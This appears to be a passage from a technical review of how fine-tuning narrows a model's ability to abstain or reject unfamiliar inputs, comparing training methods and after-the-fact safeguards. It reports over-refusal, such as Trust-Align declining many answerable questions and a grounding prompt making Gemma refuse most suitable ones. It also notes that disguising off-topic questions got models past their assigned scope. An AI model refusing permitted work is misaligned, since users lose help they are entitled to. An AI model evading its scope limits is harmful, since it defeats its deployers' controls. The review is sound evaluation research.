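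With self-distillation, accuracy on held-back facts fell about 2 points from its peak, to 90.8%, compared with a drop of about 15 points under ordinary fine-tuning. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under the ordinary method. The two larger models ended at about 95% accuracy on old facts, instead of 85% to 86%. On Alpaca, the small model ended at 85.2%, and the judge rated its replies at least as highly as those of the ordinary fine-tuned version.

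Penalizing changes to the parameters was much less effective. Pulling all the parameters towards a saved copy left accuracy at 80.9%. Elastic weight consolidation, which protects the parameters that seem to matter most for old facts, left it at 82.6%. A stronger version reached 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts.

Another experiment suggests why the outputs are a better target. While teaching the model invented place names, Kaplan and colleagues applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary. Forgetting fell from about 10 points to about 3, as it did with the full penalty. Penalizing 76 random tokens had no effect.

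This supports the interference explanation. When the question is about Milan, "Italy" and "Greece" are both plausible next tokens, so the penalty acts directly on the competition between them. A limit on parameter movement restricts a change that causes this error no more than a harmless change of equal size.

The experiments measured forgotten facts rather than abstention, which the method may not preserve. The teacher has already spent an epoch learning to answer every question, so it may have stopped abstaining, and a student trained to copy it would learn to do the same. When Kaplan and colleagues used the untouched base model as the teacher instead, the student learned new facts more slowly and did worse on old ones, probably because the teacher hadn't learned the question format.

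### SEAT and experience replay

Shen and colleagues designed SEAT to preserve abstention. It does use the untouched base model as a reference, but only for questions about invented subjects. Training has three steps:

1. Choose 80% of the parameters at random and freeze them.
2. Copy each training example and replace its subject with a random invented name. A question about a contract with Wnzatj SAS becomes the same question about a company that appears nowhere in the data.
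3. Train on the original examples, with a penalty if the model's predictions on the altered copies differ from the base model's.

If $\tilde{x}$ is an altered copy, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SEAT}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})\big)\Big]$$

where γ, set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model starts its reply to an altered question with an apology 90% of the time and with an address 10% of the time. If fine-tuning reverses those probabilities, the penalty is 1.76. If it changes them only to 80% and 20%, the penalty is 0.04. The model can therefore learn the real contract's address while losing little of its tendency to apologize when it sees a name it doesn't know.

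The next table shows how often Llama3-8B-Instruct abstained on questions about made-up things after learning the fictional contracts. Human judges scored the replies.

| Training | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0% |
| LoRA | 0% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1.6% |
| Full fine-tuning with the swapped-name penalty | 63.0% |
| Random freezing only | 80.6% |
| Experience replay | 80.6% |
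| SEAT | 95.4% |

Across both models and all three training sets, SEAT's abstention rate was 95.4% to 100%, and the models learned their new facts almost perfectly. They also recalled 99.1% of well-known facts on average, so they hadn't simply stopped answering. Llama's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 76.3% to 74.3%, while most of its other general abilities stayed level or improved slightly.

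Both parts of the method contributed. With random freezing alone, Llama still invented an address in Brussels for a contract it had never seen, whereas with SEAT it replied that it had no information about the contract. Without the penalty, choosing which parameters to freeze by their importance for abstention, rather than at random, raised the rate from 80.6% to 90.5%, but Shen and colleagues estimated that importance on the same questions they used for the test. With the penalty, random choice worked just as well.

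Experience replay, which mixes examples of abstention into the new training data at a ratio of one to one, came closest to SEAT. Its abstention rate ranged from 48.7% to 80.6%. SEAT needs no such examples, which helps when a developer lacks the data that trained the base model to abstain. But the developer could also generate examples for replay by asking the base model about invented subjects. Shen and colleagues used only one ratio, and a better mixture might close part of the gap.

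SEAT's near-perfect scores may overstate how well it generalizes, because its penalty uses random invented names and so do many of the test questions. In a harder test, models trained on contracts were asked about fictional authors, and models trained on fictional authors were asked about contracts. They abstained on 91% to 96% of the questions. This shows some transfer, but both datasets are fictional.

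The judges also seem to have been lenient at times. They accepted a long reply in which the model described how companies usually choose a shipping method but never admitted that it didn't know the answer. A search found stock phrases admitting ignorance in 83.5% to 97.7% of the SEAT models' replies.

The explanation for random freezing is also incomplete. Shen and colleagues prove that freezing parameters lowers the upper limit on how far activations can move in one step if the learning rate stays the same, but in their experiments they doubled or tripled it. The gradient for a random fifth of the parameters is about 45% as long as the full gradient, so tripling the learning rate could make a step about a third longer than in full fine-tuning. They did measure less movement on unfamiliar questions as they froze more of Llama's parameters, but the proof doesn't explain this result.

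### Training on examples to reject

Theory says that familiar inputs alone can't teach a model to detect unfamiliar ones in general. Outlier exposure responds by adding unfamiliar examples to a classifier's training data. For a familiar input $x$ with label $y$ and an unfamiliar input $x'$, the loss with $C$ classes is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(y\mid x)-\frac{\lambda}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p(c\mid x')$$

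The second term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability for $x'$, so training lowers the classifier's confidence on such examples. It is hard to choose examples that represent what users will send. LAPT, one of the methods Zhu and colleagues tested on CLIP, similarly tunes prompts on automatically gathered images of known classes and unrelated things. It improved CLIP's rejection on ImageNet but worsened it when the set of known classes changed.

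In noise-entropy regularization, Jang and Lukasiewicz generate noise from the training sentences and train the classifier to be unsure about it, so they don't need to collect outliers. They report that measures of out-of-distribution detection improved by 55% on average compared with ordinary fine-tuning. But noise is easier to recognize than fluent text on the wrong subject, so a classifier could learn to reject garbled sentences and still accept a well-written question from another field.

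Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* that the choice of training examples to reject affected classifier performance. They trained small classifiers on the internal states of frozen language models to predict whether a passage answered a question. The unanswerable examples paired a question with a passage on a related subject in one version and had no passage in the other. Using related passages instead of none raised the AUROC from 92.3% to 94.7% for a Qwen model and from 90.4% to 93.4% for a Gemma model.

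Both versions used the same labelled examples to turn scores into probabilities, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain the difference. The better classifiers also raised final answer quality on a 100-point scale, by 4.0 points for Qwen and 1.9 for Gemma, but they let through more answers to unanswerable questions. On another dataset, a classifier that used only word counts also benefited from the related passages, so part of the gain may come from superficial cues such as length. The language models stayed frozen throughout, so fine-tuning them on the same examples might have a different effect.

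### Teaching a model to say it is unsure

For generated answers, a developer can use the base model's mistakes as examples of questions it should be unsure about. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) first ask the base model every training question. They add "I am sure" to the reference answer if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The model fine-tuned on these answers responds to each new question and then completes a sentence about whether it is sure.

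On three sets of unanswerable questions, LLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion parameters declined to answer 87% to 99% of the questions after R-Tuning, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that transfers to new tasks. Their results on unfamiliar subjects were less consistent, and in two of six comparisons R-Tuning was worse than ordinary fine-tuning at assigning higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones.

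When Shen and colleagues used R-Tuning as a baseline, the models abstained 0% to 18.9% of the time, and less than 7% in five of the six tests. The scoring probably explains part of the conflict with the original results. Judges who rejected guesses wouldn't count a reply as abstention if it invented a name and then added "I am unsure", even though it expresses some doubt. The training data may also have provided little contrast, since almost every answer was new to the models, while the original tests mixed questions that the base model could and couldn't answer.

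*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) replaces the division into known and unknown with a score. The base model answers each training question five times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and a judge model checks the answers. If the share of correct answers is $s$, the example's weight in training is

$$w=\frac{5s+1}{6}$$

A fact that the model always gets right has a weight of 1. A fact that it never gets right has a weight of 1/6, and its reference answer ends with a special token meaning "I don't know". The model still guesses, but it marks the guess as unreliable, so an application can hide it from the user.

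The study compared this method with R-Tuning on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It reports how often each method marked correct answers as unsure. The last column gives the share of wrong answers marked as unsure, calculated from the accuracy and precision that the study also reports.

| Test | Method | Correct answers marked unsure | Wrong answers marked unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, general questions | R-Tuning | 50% | 90% |
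| HaluEval, general questions | Knowledge weighting | 11% | 56% |
| MedQA, medicine | R-Tuning | 75% | 90% |
| MedQA, medicine | Knowledge weighting | 22% | 51% |
| SciQ, science | R-Tuning | 44% | 74% |
| SciQ, science | Knowledge weighting | 4% | 22% |

Knowledge weighting raised far fewer false alarms, but it also missed many more wrong answers. On the medical questions, R-Tuning marked answers only slightly more accurately than random marking would have. About 80% of the model's answers were wrong, compared with 83% of the answers it marked. With knowledge weighting, 82% of all answers and 91% of marked answers were wrong.

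The new method kept its advantage on two datasets not used in its training, where it marked 17% to 20% of correct answers as uncertain, compared with 71% to 73% for R-Tuning. If R-Tuning behaved the same way in its original tests, its very high refusal rates on unanswerable questions may partly reflect a general tendency to express uncertainty.

The method averaged 37.0% accuracy on the three in-domain tests, compared with 38.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the "I don't know" token but keeping the weights raised accuracy to 39.2%, so learning to express doubt caused the loss. The method also requires at least five extra answers and five judgments for every training question.

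### How well learned abstention transfers

Abstention learned on one kind of error can also fail to carry over to another. Cheang and colleagues' LLaMA model learned to refuse most questions that led to blind guesses, but few that led to errors of association. After training on errors of association, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind and 23.5% of those that led to blind guesses. More examples might help, but a model can't learn from them to separate questions that produce nearly the same internal states.

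Even successful transfer can have serious drawbacks. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests models with 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft*. An older version of the game's documentation answers 700 of them, and the other 300 are about features the developers added later. Each model received five passages from the older version. On questions about new features, it got credit for admitting that it lacked the answer, but not for denying that the feature existed.

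Trust-Align 3B is a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain when documents don't support an answer. It abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the original model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

Suppose that 900 of a specialist's next 1,000 questions have an answer in its documents. At those rates, a model trained with Trust-Align would correctly abstain on 89 of the other 100, while the original model would abstain on 36. But the Trust-Align model would also decline 508 of the 900 answerable questions. Some of these refusals would be sensible, because the search in the test failed to find the right passage for 9% of the answerable questions. The original model would also decline some answerable questions.

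Thakur and colleagues found the same trade-off in two other models trained to abstain. None of the models trained this way had a clearly better balance of attempts and correct abstentions than the best general models. Abstention training made the models more cautious, but it doesn't seem to have made them much better at distinguishing questions they should answer from those they should decline.

Reinforcement learning can explicitly weigh the error of answering when the model should abstain against the error of abstaining when it should answer. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on questions about what was true at a particular time, some of which had no answer. Adding reinforcement learning improved correct abstention on the unanswerable questions by 20% over supervised fine-tuning alone. But they report that supervised fine-tuning made the models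 overconfident and that reinforcement learning carried similar risks.

The reward may be part of the reason. A correct abstention earned 1 point, and an exactly correct answer earned 2. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a question has no answer and a 35% chance that the model's best guess is exactly right. Abstaining earns 0.6 points on average and guessing earns at least 0.7, so the reward encourages guessing even though the question probably has no answer. A specialist model would need a different reward if its false answers were especially harmful.

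### Why updating few parameters is no guarantee

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning has not consistently preserved rejection. Learned prompts kept most of CLIP's ability to reject images from other sources, but LoRA eliminated or greatly reduced abstention in Shen and colleagues' chat models. Random freezing left about 1.6 billion of Llama's 8 billion parameters free to change, far more than LoRA trains, yet abstention after learning the contracts was 80.6% with freezing and 0% with LoRA.

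A small update can have a large effect if it acts on every input. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices and $r$, the rank, sets how thin they are. Shen and colleagues used $r=8$ and $\alpha=32$, which multiplies the product $BA$ by 4. Even at rank 1, the update adds the vector $b\,(a^\top h)$ to the layer's output for an input $h$, apart from the multiplier. If $a^\top h$ is about the same for every question, the update pushes all of the model's replies in the same direction *b*, which could be towards answering. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes 8,192 trainable numbers, about 0.05% of the matrix.

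Learned prompts for CLIP leave an image's features unchanged because they alter only the captions' features. Altering the captions' features can still harm rejection, as it did when Zhu and colleagues gave a tuned model new classes.

Kaplan and colleagues' results are also evidence against judging a method by how many parameters it trains. With LoRA, their small model kept more of its old facts at rank 64 than at rank 16 (83.4% against 81.4%), although rank 64 trains four times as many parameters. A developer should check whether an update can change the features or outputs that rejection depends on, and then test the tuned model.

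### The methods compared

The results come from different tests, so the percentages in different rows don't rank the methods.

| Method | Data needed beyond the fine-tuning set | Measured effect | Cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | OOD examples to choose when to stop | FPR95 of 25.4% instead of 61.8% | Can lower accuracy and new-class detection | RoBERTa, film reviews |
| Linear probing first | None | Non-semantic FPR95 of 60.3% instead of 81.0% | Semantic FPR95 rises by 7.7 points | RoBERTa, four non-semantic tests |
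| Margin-based loss | None | Non-semantic FPR95 of 51.7% instead of 81.0% | Semantic FPR95 rises by 3.7 points | RoBERTa, four non-semantic tests |
| Training attention layers only | None | 93.1% accuracy on old facts instead of 78.0% | Learns only 1% of new facts | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Self-distillation | Known facts for the first epoch, though Alpaca needed none | 90.8% accuracy on old facts instead of 78.0% | Running a second model in training | Same Qwen model, similar gains in two larger models |
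| SEAT | None | 95% to 100% abstention instead of 0% | Running the base model on altered examples | Two chat models, made-up questions |
| Experience replay | Examples of abstention | 49% to 81% abstention instead of 0% | Up to twice as much training data | Same as SEAT |
| Noise-entropy regularization | None | OOD measures improve by 55% on average | May miss fluent OOD text | Text classifiers |
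| R-Tuning | Base model's answers to the training questions | Declines 87% to 99% of unanswerable questions, but 0% to 19% in SEAT's tests | Marks 44% to 75% of correct answers unsure | Language models, 3 to 13 billion parameters |
| Knowledge weighting | Five answers per training question, with judgments | Marks 22% to 56% of wrong answers unsure | Marks 4% to 22% of correct answers unsure | Llama, 3 billion parameters |
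| Refusal tuning | 1,000 refusals and 1,000 correct answers | Refuses 82% of blind guesses and 28% of errors of association | Refuses 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly | LLaMA, 8 billion parameters |
| Trust-Align | Examples of abstention | 89.3% correct abstention instead of 35.7% | Attempts only 43.6% of answerable questions | Qwen, 3 billion parameters, *Minecraft* questions |

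## Safeguards added after fine-tuning

If narrow fine-tuning has made a model worse at rejecting unfamiliar inputs, its developer can leave the model unchanged and add a detector, a correction to its outputs or an extra instruction. Some of these safeguards undo part of the damage, and others bypass the fine-tuned model altogether.

### Letting the base model judge familiarity

The simplest safeguard is to keep a copy of the base model and use it to check whether an input is familiar, while the fine-tuned model does the task. Fine-tuning can't damage this detector because the copy's parameters never change.

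Barkley and colleagues fit such a detector using only unlabelled ID inputs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a sample of ID inputs through the frozen base model and save the features. For text, average the features over all tokens.
2. Compute the mean feature vector $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and add a small constant to each diagonal entry of $\Sigma$.
3. Give each new input with features $z$ the score $S(x)=-(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$.
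4. Choose a threshold from the scores of ID inputs, and reject anything that scores lower.

The constant in step 2 makes it possible to invert $\Sigma$ even if the sample is small.

This works well on images with a strong enough encoder, as the DINOv3 results showed. On CLINC150's requests to digital assistants, the AUROC was 79.1% with a frozen BERT and 90.3% with a frozen 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 82.1% for the best fine-tuned BERT detector in the comparison. With film reviews as the ID data, however, the best fine-tuned BERT detector scored highest (98.1%), followed by the frozen BERT (96.5%) and the frozen Qwen3 (95.1%).

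The main drawback is a second forward pass, because each input must go through the base model as well as the specialist. This roughly doubles the computation for a classifier. The added share is smaller for a generative model, because the base model only reads the prompt. Full fine-tuning also requires storing two complete models, whereas a developer who used LoRA can switch off the added matrices to recover the base model. A smaller frozen model could also work. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters still had an AUROC of 85.6% on CLINC150.

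Barkley and colleagues suggest running the detector before a language model starts to answer. If the frozen model also generates the answer, its features are already available, and their more elaborate detector adds only about 5.4 milliseconds. In their example, the threshold accepts 99% of in-distribution requests, so it should wrongly reject about 1% of similar requests. They demonstrate it only on individual requests, which doesn't establish how many out-of-distribution requests would get through.

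### Combining the two models

A frozen base model can be poor at spotting new classes from a familiar source, the case where fine-tuning helped RoBERTa most. Chen and colleagues designed a score called GNOME to combine the strengths of both models. GNOME first computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, once with the base model's features ($d_{\text{base}}$) and once with the fine-tuned model's ($d_{\text{ft}}$). Unlike the previous detector, it needs class labels to compute these means.

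The two distances can be on very different scales. GNOME therefore subtracts from each its mean $m$ on ID validation data, divides by its standard deviation $s$ on the same data, and averages the results:

$$S_{\text{GNOME}}(x)=-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{d_{\text{base}}(x)-m_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{base}}}+\frac{d_{\text{ft}}(x)-m_{\text{ft}}}{s_{\text{ft}}}\right]$$

Suppose a news classifier receives a recipe from a cooking website and a news article on a topic it has no label for. In this invented example, in-distribution articles have a mean distance of 1,000 in the base model, with a standard deviation of 100, and a mean distance of 20 in the fine-tuned model, with a standard deviation of 4. Each model's detector rejects any input with a standardized distance above 1.6.

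| Input | Base distance | Standardized | Fine-tuned distance | Standardized | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 1,500 | 5.0 | 22 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| New news topic | 1,050 | 0.5 | 36 | 4.0 | 2.25 |

The base model alone would accept the new topic, and the fine-tuned model alone would accept the recipe, but the average of their scores rejects both. Averaging the raw distances instead would have let the new topic through, because its average of 543 is well within the normal variation around the in-distribution average of 510.

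The next table compares the FPR95 of GNOME, its two components, and the margin-based training loss, which had the best average among earlier methods on the eight tests. In the cross-task tests, the OOD text comes from a different task.

| Detector | Non-semantic shift | Semantic shift | Average of eight tests | Cross-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.9% | 70.7% | 50.3% | 17.9% |
| Fine-tuned model | 81.0% | 33.9% | 57.4% | 32.3% |
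| Margin-based loss | 51.7% | 37.6% | 44.6% | 24.0% |
| GNOME | 36.9% | 36.1% | 36.5% | 13.0% |

GNOME came close to the better of its two components on each kind of shift. It improved the average by 8.13 points over the best earlier method and the cross-task result by 4.88 points. The cross-task gain came entirely from the film-review classifier, because the base model's error on newsgroup posts was already almost zero.

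Combining five separately fine-tuned models lowered the average FPR95 only from 57.4% to 55.4%, so running more models doesn't alone explain the gain. When the distances weren't standardized, the error rose from 36.9% to 44.0% under non-semantic shift and from 13.0% to 20.5% in the cross-task tests.

Better base features would shrink GNOME's advantage. With features averaged over all tokens in the first and last layers, the base model alone had an average FPR95 of 41.8%, lower than with the margin-based loss. GNOME had 35.9% with the same features. GNOME also helps little when both models score an input as familiar. When the ID data were Wikipedia comments, it still accepted 85.9% of tweets as ID.

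### Correcting the logits

A second model is unnecessary if fine-tuning has only biased the outputs. As the image experiments showed, fine-tuning on some of a classifier's classes can lower the logits of all the others by similar amounts. Mai and colleagues compensate by adding a constant γ to the logit of every absent class before picking the highest:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_c\big(f_c(x)+\gamma\,\mathbf{1}[c\in U]\big)$$

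Here $U$ is the set of absent classes, and the bracketed term is 1 for those classes and 0 for the rest. In the earlier violin example, fine-tuning lowered the violin and cello logits by 3, so setting γ to 3 would restore the right answer.

The best γ depends on images of the absent classes, which the developer may not have. Mai and colleagues propose two ways to estimate it from the fine-tuning data:

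- **Average logit gap.** For each training image, take the average logit of the incorrect fine-tuning classes and subtract the average logit of the absent classes. Then average this gap over all the images.
- **Pseudo cross-validation.** Split the fine-tuning classes into two groups, fine-tune the base model on one and treat the other as absent. Pick the γ that balances accuracy on the two groups, and repeat with three different splits.

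The table shows how each estimate changed accuracy. The varied collections range from textures to satellite images, and their base model was CLIP.

| Images | Correction | Fine-tuning classes | Absent classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches and artwork | None | 81.3% | 3.5% | 43.3% |
| | Logit gap | 80.3% | 30.5% | 55.9% |
| | Cross-validation | 60.1% | 54.0% | 57.1% |
| Household and office objects | None | 88.3% | 22.4% | 53.5% |
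| | Logit gap | 87.7% | 44.9% | 65.0% |
| | Cross-validation | 82.3% | 63.1% | 72.2% |
| Varied collections | None | 86.4% | 39.1% | 62.8% |
| | Logit gap | 85.3% | 48.2% | 66.8% |
| | Cross-validation | 47.1% | 67.8% | 57.4% |

The logit gap is the safer choice. It lowered accuracy on the fine-tuning classes by about one point or less and always improved overall accuracy. Cross-validation recovered more accuracy on the absent classes, but it overcorrected on the varied collections, where overall accuracy fell below its uncorrected level.

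The correction adds the same γ to every absent class's score, which changes how readily the model picks an absent class but not how those classes rank against each other. It can therefore repair a prior shift but not feature distortion. If fine-tuning has left "cello" above "violin" for a picture of a violin, adding γ to both doesn't change that order. The correction also requires the model to have an output for the absent class. Without one, a developer would have to reset the threshold of an OOD score instead.

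### Averaging the weights

A developer can also mix the two models' parameters. If $\theta_0$ contains the base model's parameters and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned model's, the mixture is

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\theta_0+\lambda\theta_1$$

where λ runs from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than the specialist.

The linear network from the theory section shows why averaging might help. Fine-tuning gave it a head of 1.25 and the feature $1.60x_1+x_2$, so it computed about $2x_1+1.25x_2$ instead of the correct $2x_1+2x_2$. Linear probing gave the base model a head of 2 and left its feature at $x_1+x_2$. Averaging the two models' parameters equally gives a head of 1.625 and the feature $1.30x_1+x_2$, which compute about $2.11x_1+1.63x_2$. This halves the fine-tuned network's error on the unfamiliar input (0, 1) but introduces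 a small error on the familiar input (1, 0).

*DaWin* (2024) describes weight mixing as a way to balance accuracy on familiar and shifted data, and tests several mixtures on CLIP. But Mai and colleagues cite an earlier study by Tu and colleagues in which mixing the weights did too little to preserve accuracy on classes absent from the fine-tuning data.

There is much less evidence about rejection. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests a method that learns how to average weights and adds a correction for their dominant components. On a ResNet-50, the method detected OOD inputs better than ordinary fine-tuning with the maximum softmax probability score, but results with the Mahalanobis score were mixed. This suggests that weight averaging can improve some OOD scores, but it doesn't directly show that mixing a base model back into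 a specialist restores rejection. A developer who tries this should measure rejection at several values of λ.

### Giving a language model the option to abstain

For multiple-choice questions, the simplest safeguard is to add an option to abstain. In MedAbstain, Machcha and colleagues found that the effect varied widely between models. With step-by-step reasoning and no worked examples, Phi-4 abstained on 2.3% of complete questions from the AMBOSS collection, and adding the option barely changed its accuracy. When a key fact was missing, it abstained 7.6% of the time. GPT-4.1 never abstained on either kind of question.

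By contrast, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 56.4% of the complete questions, and its accuracy fell from 45.9% to 24.9%, a loss of almost half its correct answers. It was right on 57% of the questions it still answered, which is somewhat better than if it had chosen at random which ones to answer.

Worked examples appeared to help some models. Without them, Qwen3-8B abstained on 6.4% of complete questions and 8.1% of questions with a missing fact. With four examples, the rates were 6.0% and 27.1%. However, only the examples for incomplete questions came from a pool in which abstaining was sometimes the right answer. The wider gap may therefore partly reflect the choice of examples rather than an improved ability to notice missing facts.

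In the small human check described earlier, the Qwen models abstained unnecessarily only twice, so their main fault was abstaining too rarely.

### Repeating the instructions

Specialist models that answer free-form questions need a different kind of prompt. In OffTopicEval, Lei and colleagues added one of two instructions after the user's message. P-ground tells the model to forget the text above, focus on its original instructions and decide whether to respond. Q-ground tells it to rewrite the message as the shortest equivalent question and then decide. Both require the reply to begin with "Yes" or "No", so part of their effect may come from forcing an explicit decision.

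The table shows how often models accepted suitable questions and refused disguised off-topic ones in English.

| Model | Suitable accepted: no addition | Q-ground | P-ground | Disguised refused: no addition | Q-ground | P-ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 91.4% | 98.3% | 4.2% | 37.1% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 84.6% | 88.6% | 86.2% | 24.0% | 73.3% | 96.8% |
| Phi-4 | 95.1% | 90.8% | 84.4% | 27.8% | 75.1% | 80.0% |
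| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 76.3% | 79.7% | 76.4% | 89.4% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7% | 92.7% | 37.1% | 18.2% | 19.5% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 63.4% | 74.5% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 81.9% | 56.6% | 37.3% | 70.6% | 93.8% |

The P-ground prompt raised Llama 3.3 70B's combined score on the benchmark, the harmonic mean of acceptance and refusal, by 41 points, though the model accepted about one fewer suitable question in 75. With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B refused almost two thirds of suitable questions. Results in one language also may not carry over to another. P-ground slightly raised Mistral's acceptance of suitable questions in English but cut it from 66.6% to 18.6% in Hindi.

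These are general models that follow instructions well. Narrow fine-tuning may weaken that ability too. If it does, repeating the instructions would help a fine-tuned model less.

Training models to make the same check themselves made them refuse fewer off-topic questions. Lei and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B on 2,000 questions for ten assistants. Qwen3's refusal rate on undisguised off-topic questions fell from 59.6% to 2.9%, and Gemma's fell from 94.2% to 53.6%. A shortage of refusals in the training data can't explain these drops, because half the questions were off-topic and paired with a refusal. One possible cause is that the models had written the answers to on-topic questions without seeing any assistant's instructions, so training on those answers may have taught them to ignore such instructions.

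### A separate gate in front of the specialist

A scope classifier, or gate, checks each message before the specialist receives it and either passes it on or sends it elsewhere, so the decision doesn't depend on the specialist's judgment. A gate that judges each message separately also stops one mistake from leading to others. Lei and colleagues found that after Llama 3.3 70B, acting as a human-resources assistant, had answered a disguised off-topic question, its refusal rate on others fell from 68.9% to 2.8%. But such a gate may reject a reasonable follow-up, such as "what about the other one?", because it lacks the context.

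OffTopicEval gives some idea of how well a strong general model could judge whether questions are in scope, although the models it tested also answered the questions.

| Model | Suitable questions wrongly refused | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
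| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 are much more capable. Still, two of them refused at least 95% of both kinds of off-topic question while accepting most suitable ones. Lei and colleagues also show that disguising a coding question further could get GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer it, even though it fell outside their assigned role. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't rule out that users can deliberately evade the safeguard.

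Even a low rate of false rejection matters when most messages are in scope. Suppose 950 of 1,000 messages are in scope. A gate with Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rates would reject all 50 out-of-scope messages, but it would also reject about 50 in-scope ones, so about half of its rejections would be wrong. The earlier comparison of RoBERTa and Claude on CLINC150 showed a similar trade-off between catching out-of-scope requests and wrongly rejecting in-scope ones.

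A scope classifier also can't catch every question that a specialist model should decline. A question about a contract that doesn't exist is on topic for a model trained on contracts, so the classifier would let it through. The specialist, or a check on the documents behind its answer, would still have to detect that the specialist lacks the information to answer.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

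Conformal prediction can turn a model's scores into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate. For an input $x$ with correct answer $y$ and a chosen error rate α, the set $C(x)$ satisfies

$$P\big(y\in C(x)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

To see why, suppose α is 0.1 and a developer has 99 calibration questions with known answers. The developer scores each correct answer as one minus the probability the model assigns it, as in MedAbstain, and sets the threshold at the 90th smallest score. If a new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its correct answer's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores. That score is therefore at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time.

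The argument holds even for a bad model, but the sets will be too large to be useful. An accurate model can also produce such sets if its probabilities are uninformative. On AMBOSS questions, GPT-4.1 was 82.4% accurate with step-by-step reasoning, yet its sets averaged 5.1 options, almost the whole list.

The guarantee no longer holds when new inputs stop resembling the calibration data, because a new input is then no longer equally likely to take any rank and might nearly always rank last. If a skin classifier has no class for eczema, no set it produces for an eczema image can contain the right answer. If 20% of a clinic's images show unlisted conditions and the sets cover 90% of the rest, overall coverage is 72%. The set for an eczema image could still contain a single tumour type, which a doctor might mistake for certainty.

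A developer can also use conformal prediction to set a gate's threshold on an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, based on a sample of familiar inputs. If future familiar inputs come from the same source as the sample, this limits the share of them that the gate wrongly rejects, but it does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the gate accepts.

Machcha and colleagues concluded from the set sizes that adding an abstention option raised uncertainty more than removing a key fact did. Part of that increase is automatic, because the sets can include one more option. In one condition, GPT-4o mini's average set grew from 5.71 to 6.71 options, an increase equal to the one option added.

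### Matching the safeguard to the failure

The right safeguard depends on whether the fine-tuned model has lost information about its inputs, has a biased threshold for flagging unfamiliar ones, or recognizes an unfamiliar input but answers anyway.

| Safeguard | Failure it can repair | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen base model as detector | Feature distortion or collapse in the specialist | Misses inputs that the base model can't distinguish either |
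| GNOME | The same, plus the base model's weakness on new classes | Needs class labels and two forward passes |
| New threshold for an OOD score | Prior shift | Can't improve the ranking of inputs |
| Logit correction | Prior shift against classes that the model still has outputs for | Can't help with classes that have no output |
| Weight averaging | Possibly some feature distortion | Little direct evidence on rejection |
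| Abstention option | No way to decline a multiple-choice question | Some models ignore it and others overuse it |
| Grounding prompt | Answering off-topic questions despite instructions | Can cause many false refusals |
| Separate scope gate | A specialist's habit of answering off-topic questions | Passes on-topic questions that the specialist can't answer |
| Conformal prediction | A badly set threshold on familiar data | No guarantee for unfamiliar inputs |

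## Testing a specialist and estimating its risk

To choose sensibly among these safeguards, a developer first needs to know how fine-tuning changed the model. This requires running the same test under the same conditions on the fine-tuned model and a saved copy of the base model.

### Setting up the comparison

Both models should receive the same inputs, with the same prompt and decoding settings, because the prompt alone can account for most of an apparent effect of training. Thakur and colleagues tested Abstain-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to abstain. With the prompt template from its training, Abstain-R1 abstained on 87.7% of the questions about new *Minecraft* features. The original model abstained on 35.7% with the study's standard prompt and 75.7% with Abstain-R1's template, so the template accounted for 40 points of the 52-point difference.

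Since fine-tuning can improve one kind of rejection and harm another, the test should cover several kinds of unfamiliar input, along with familiar ones.

| Input | Skin-lesion classifier | Assistant trained on supply contracts |
|---|---|---|
| New class, same task | Eczema | A question about a lease |
| Same task, another source | A melanoma photographed at another clinic | A supply contract in another company's format |
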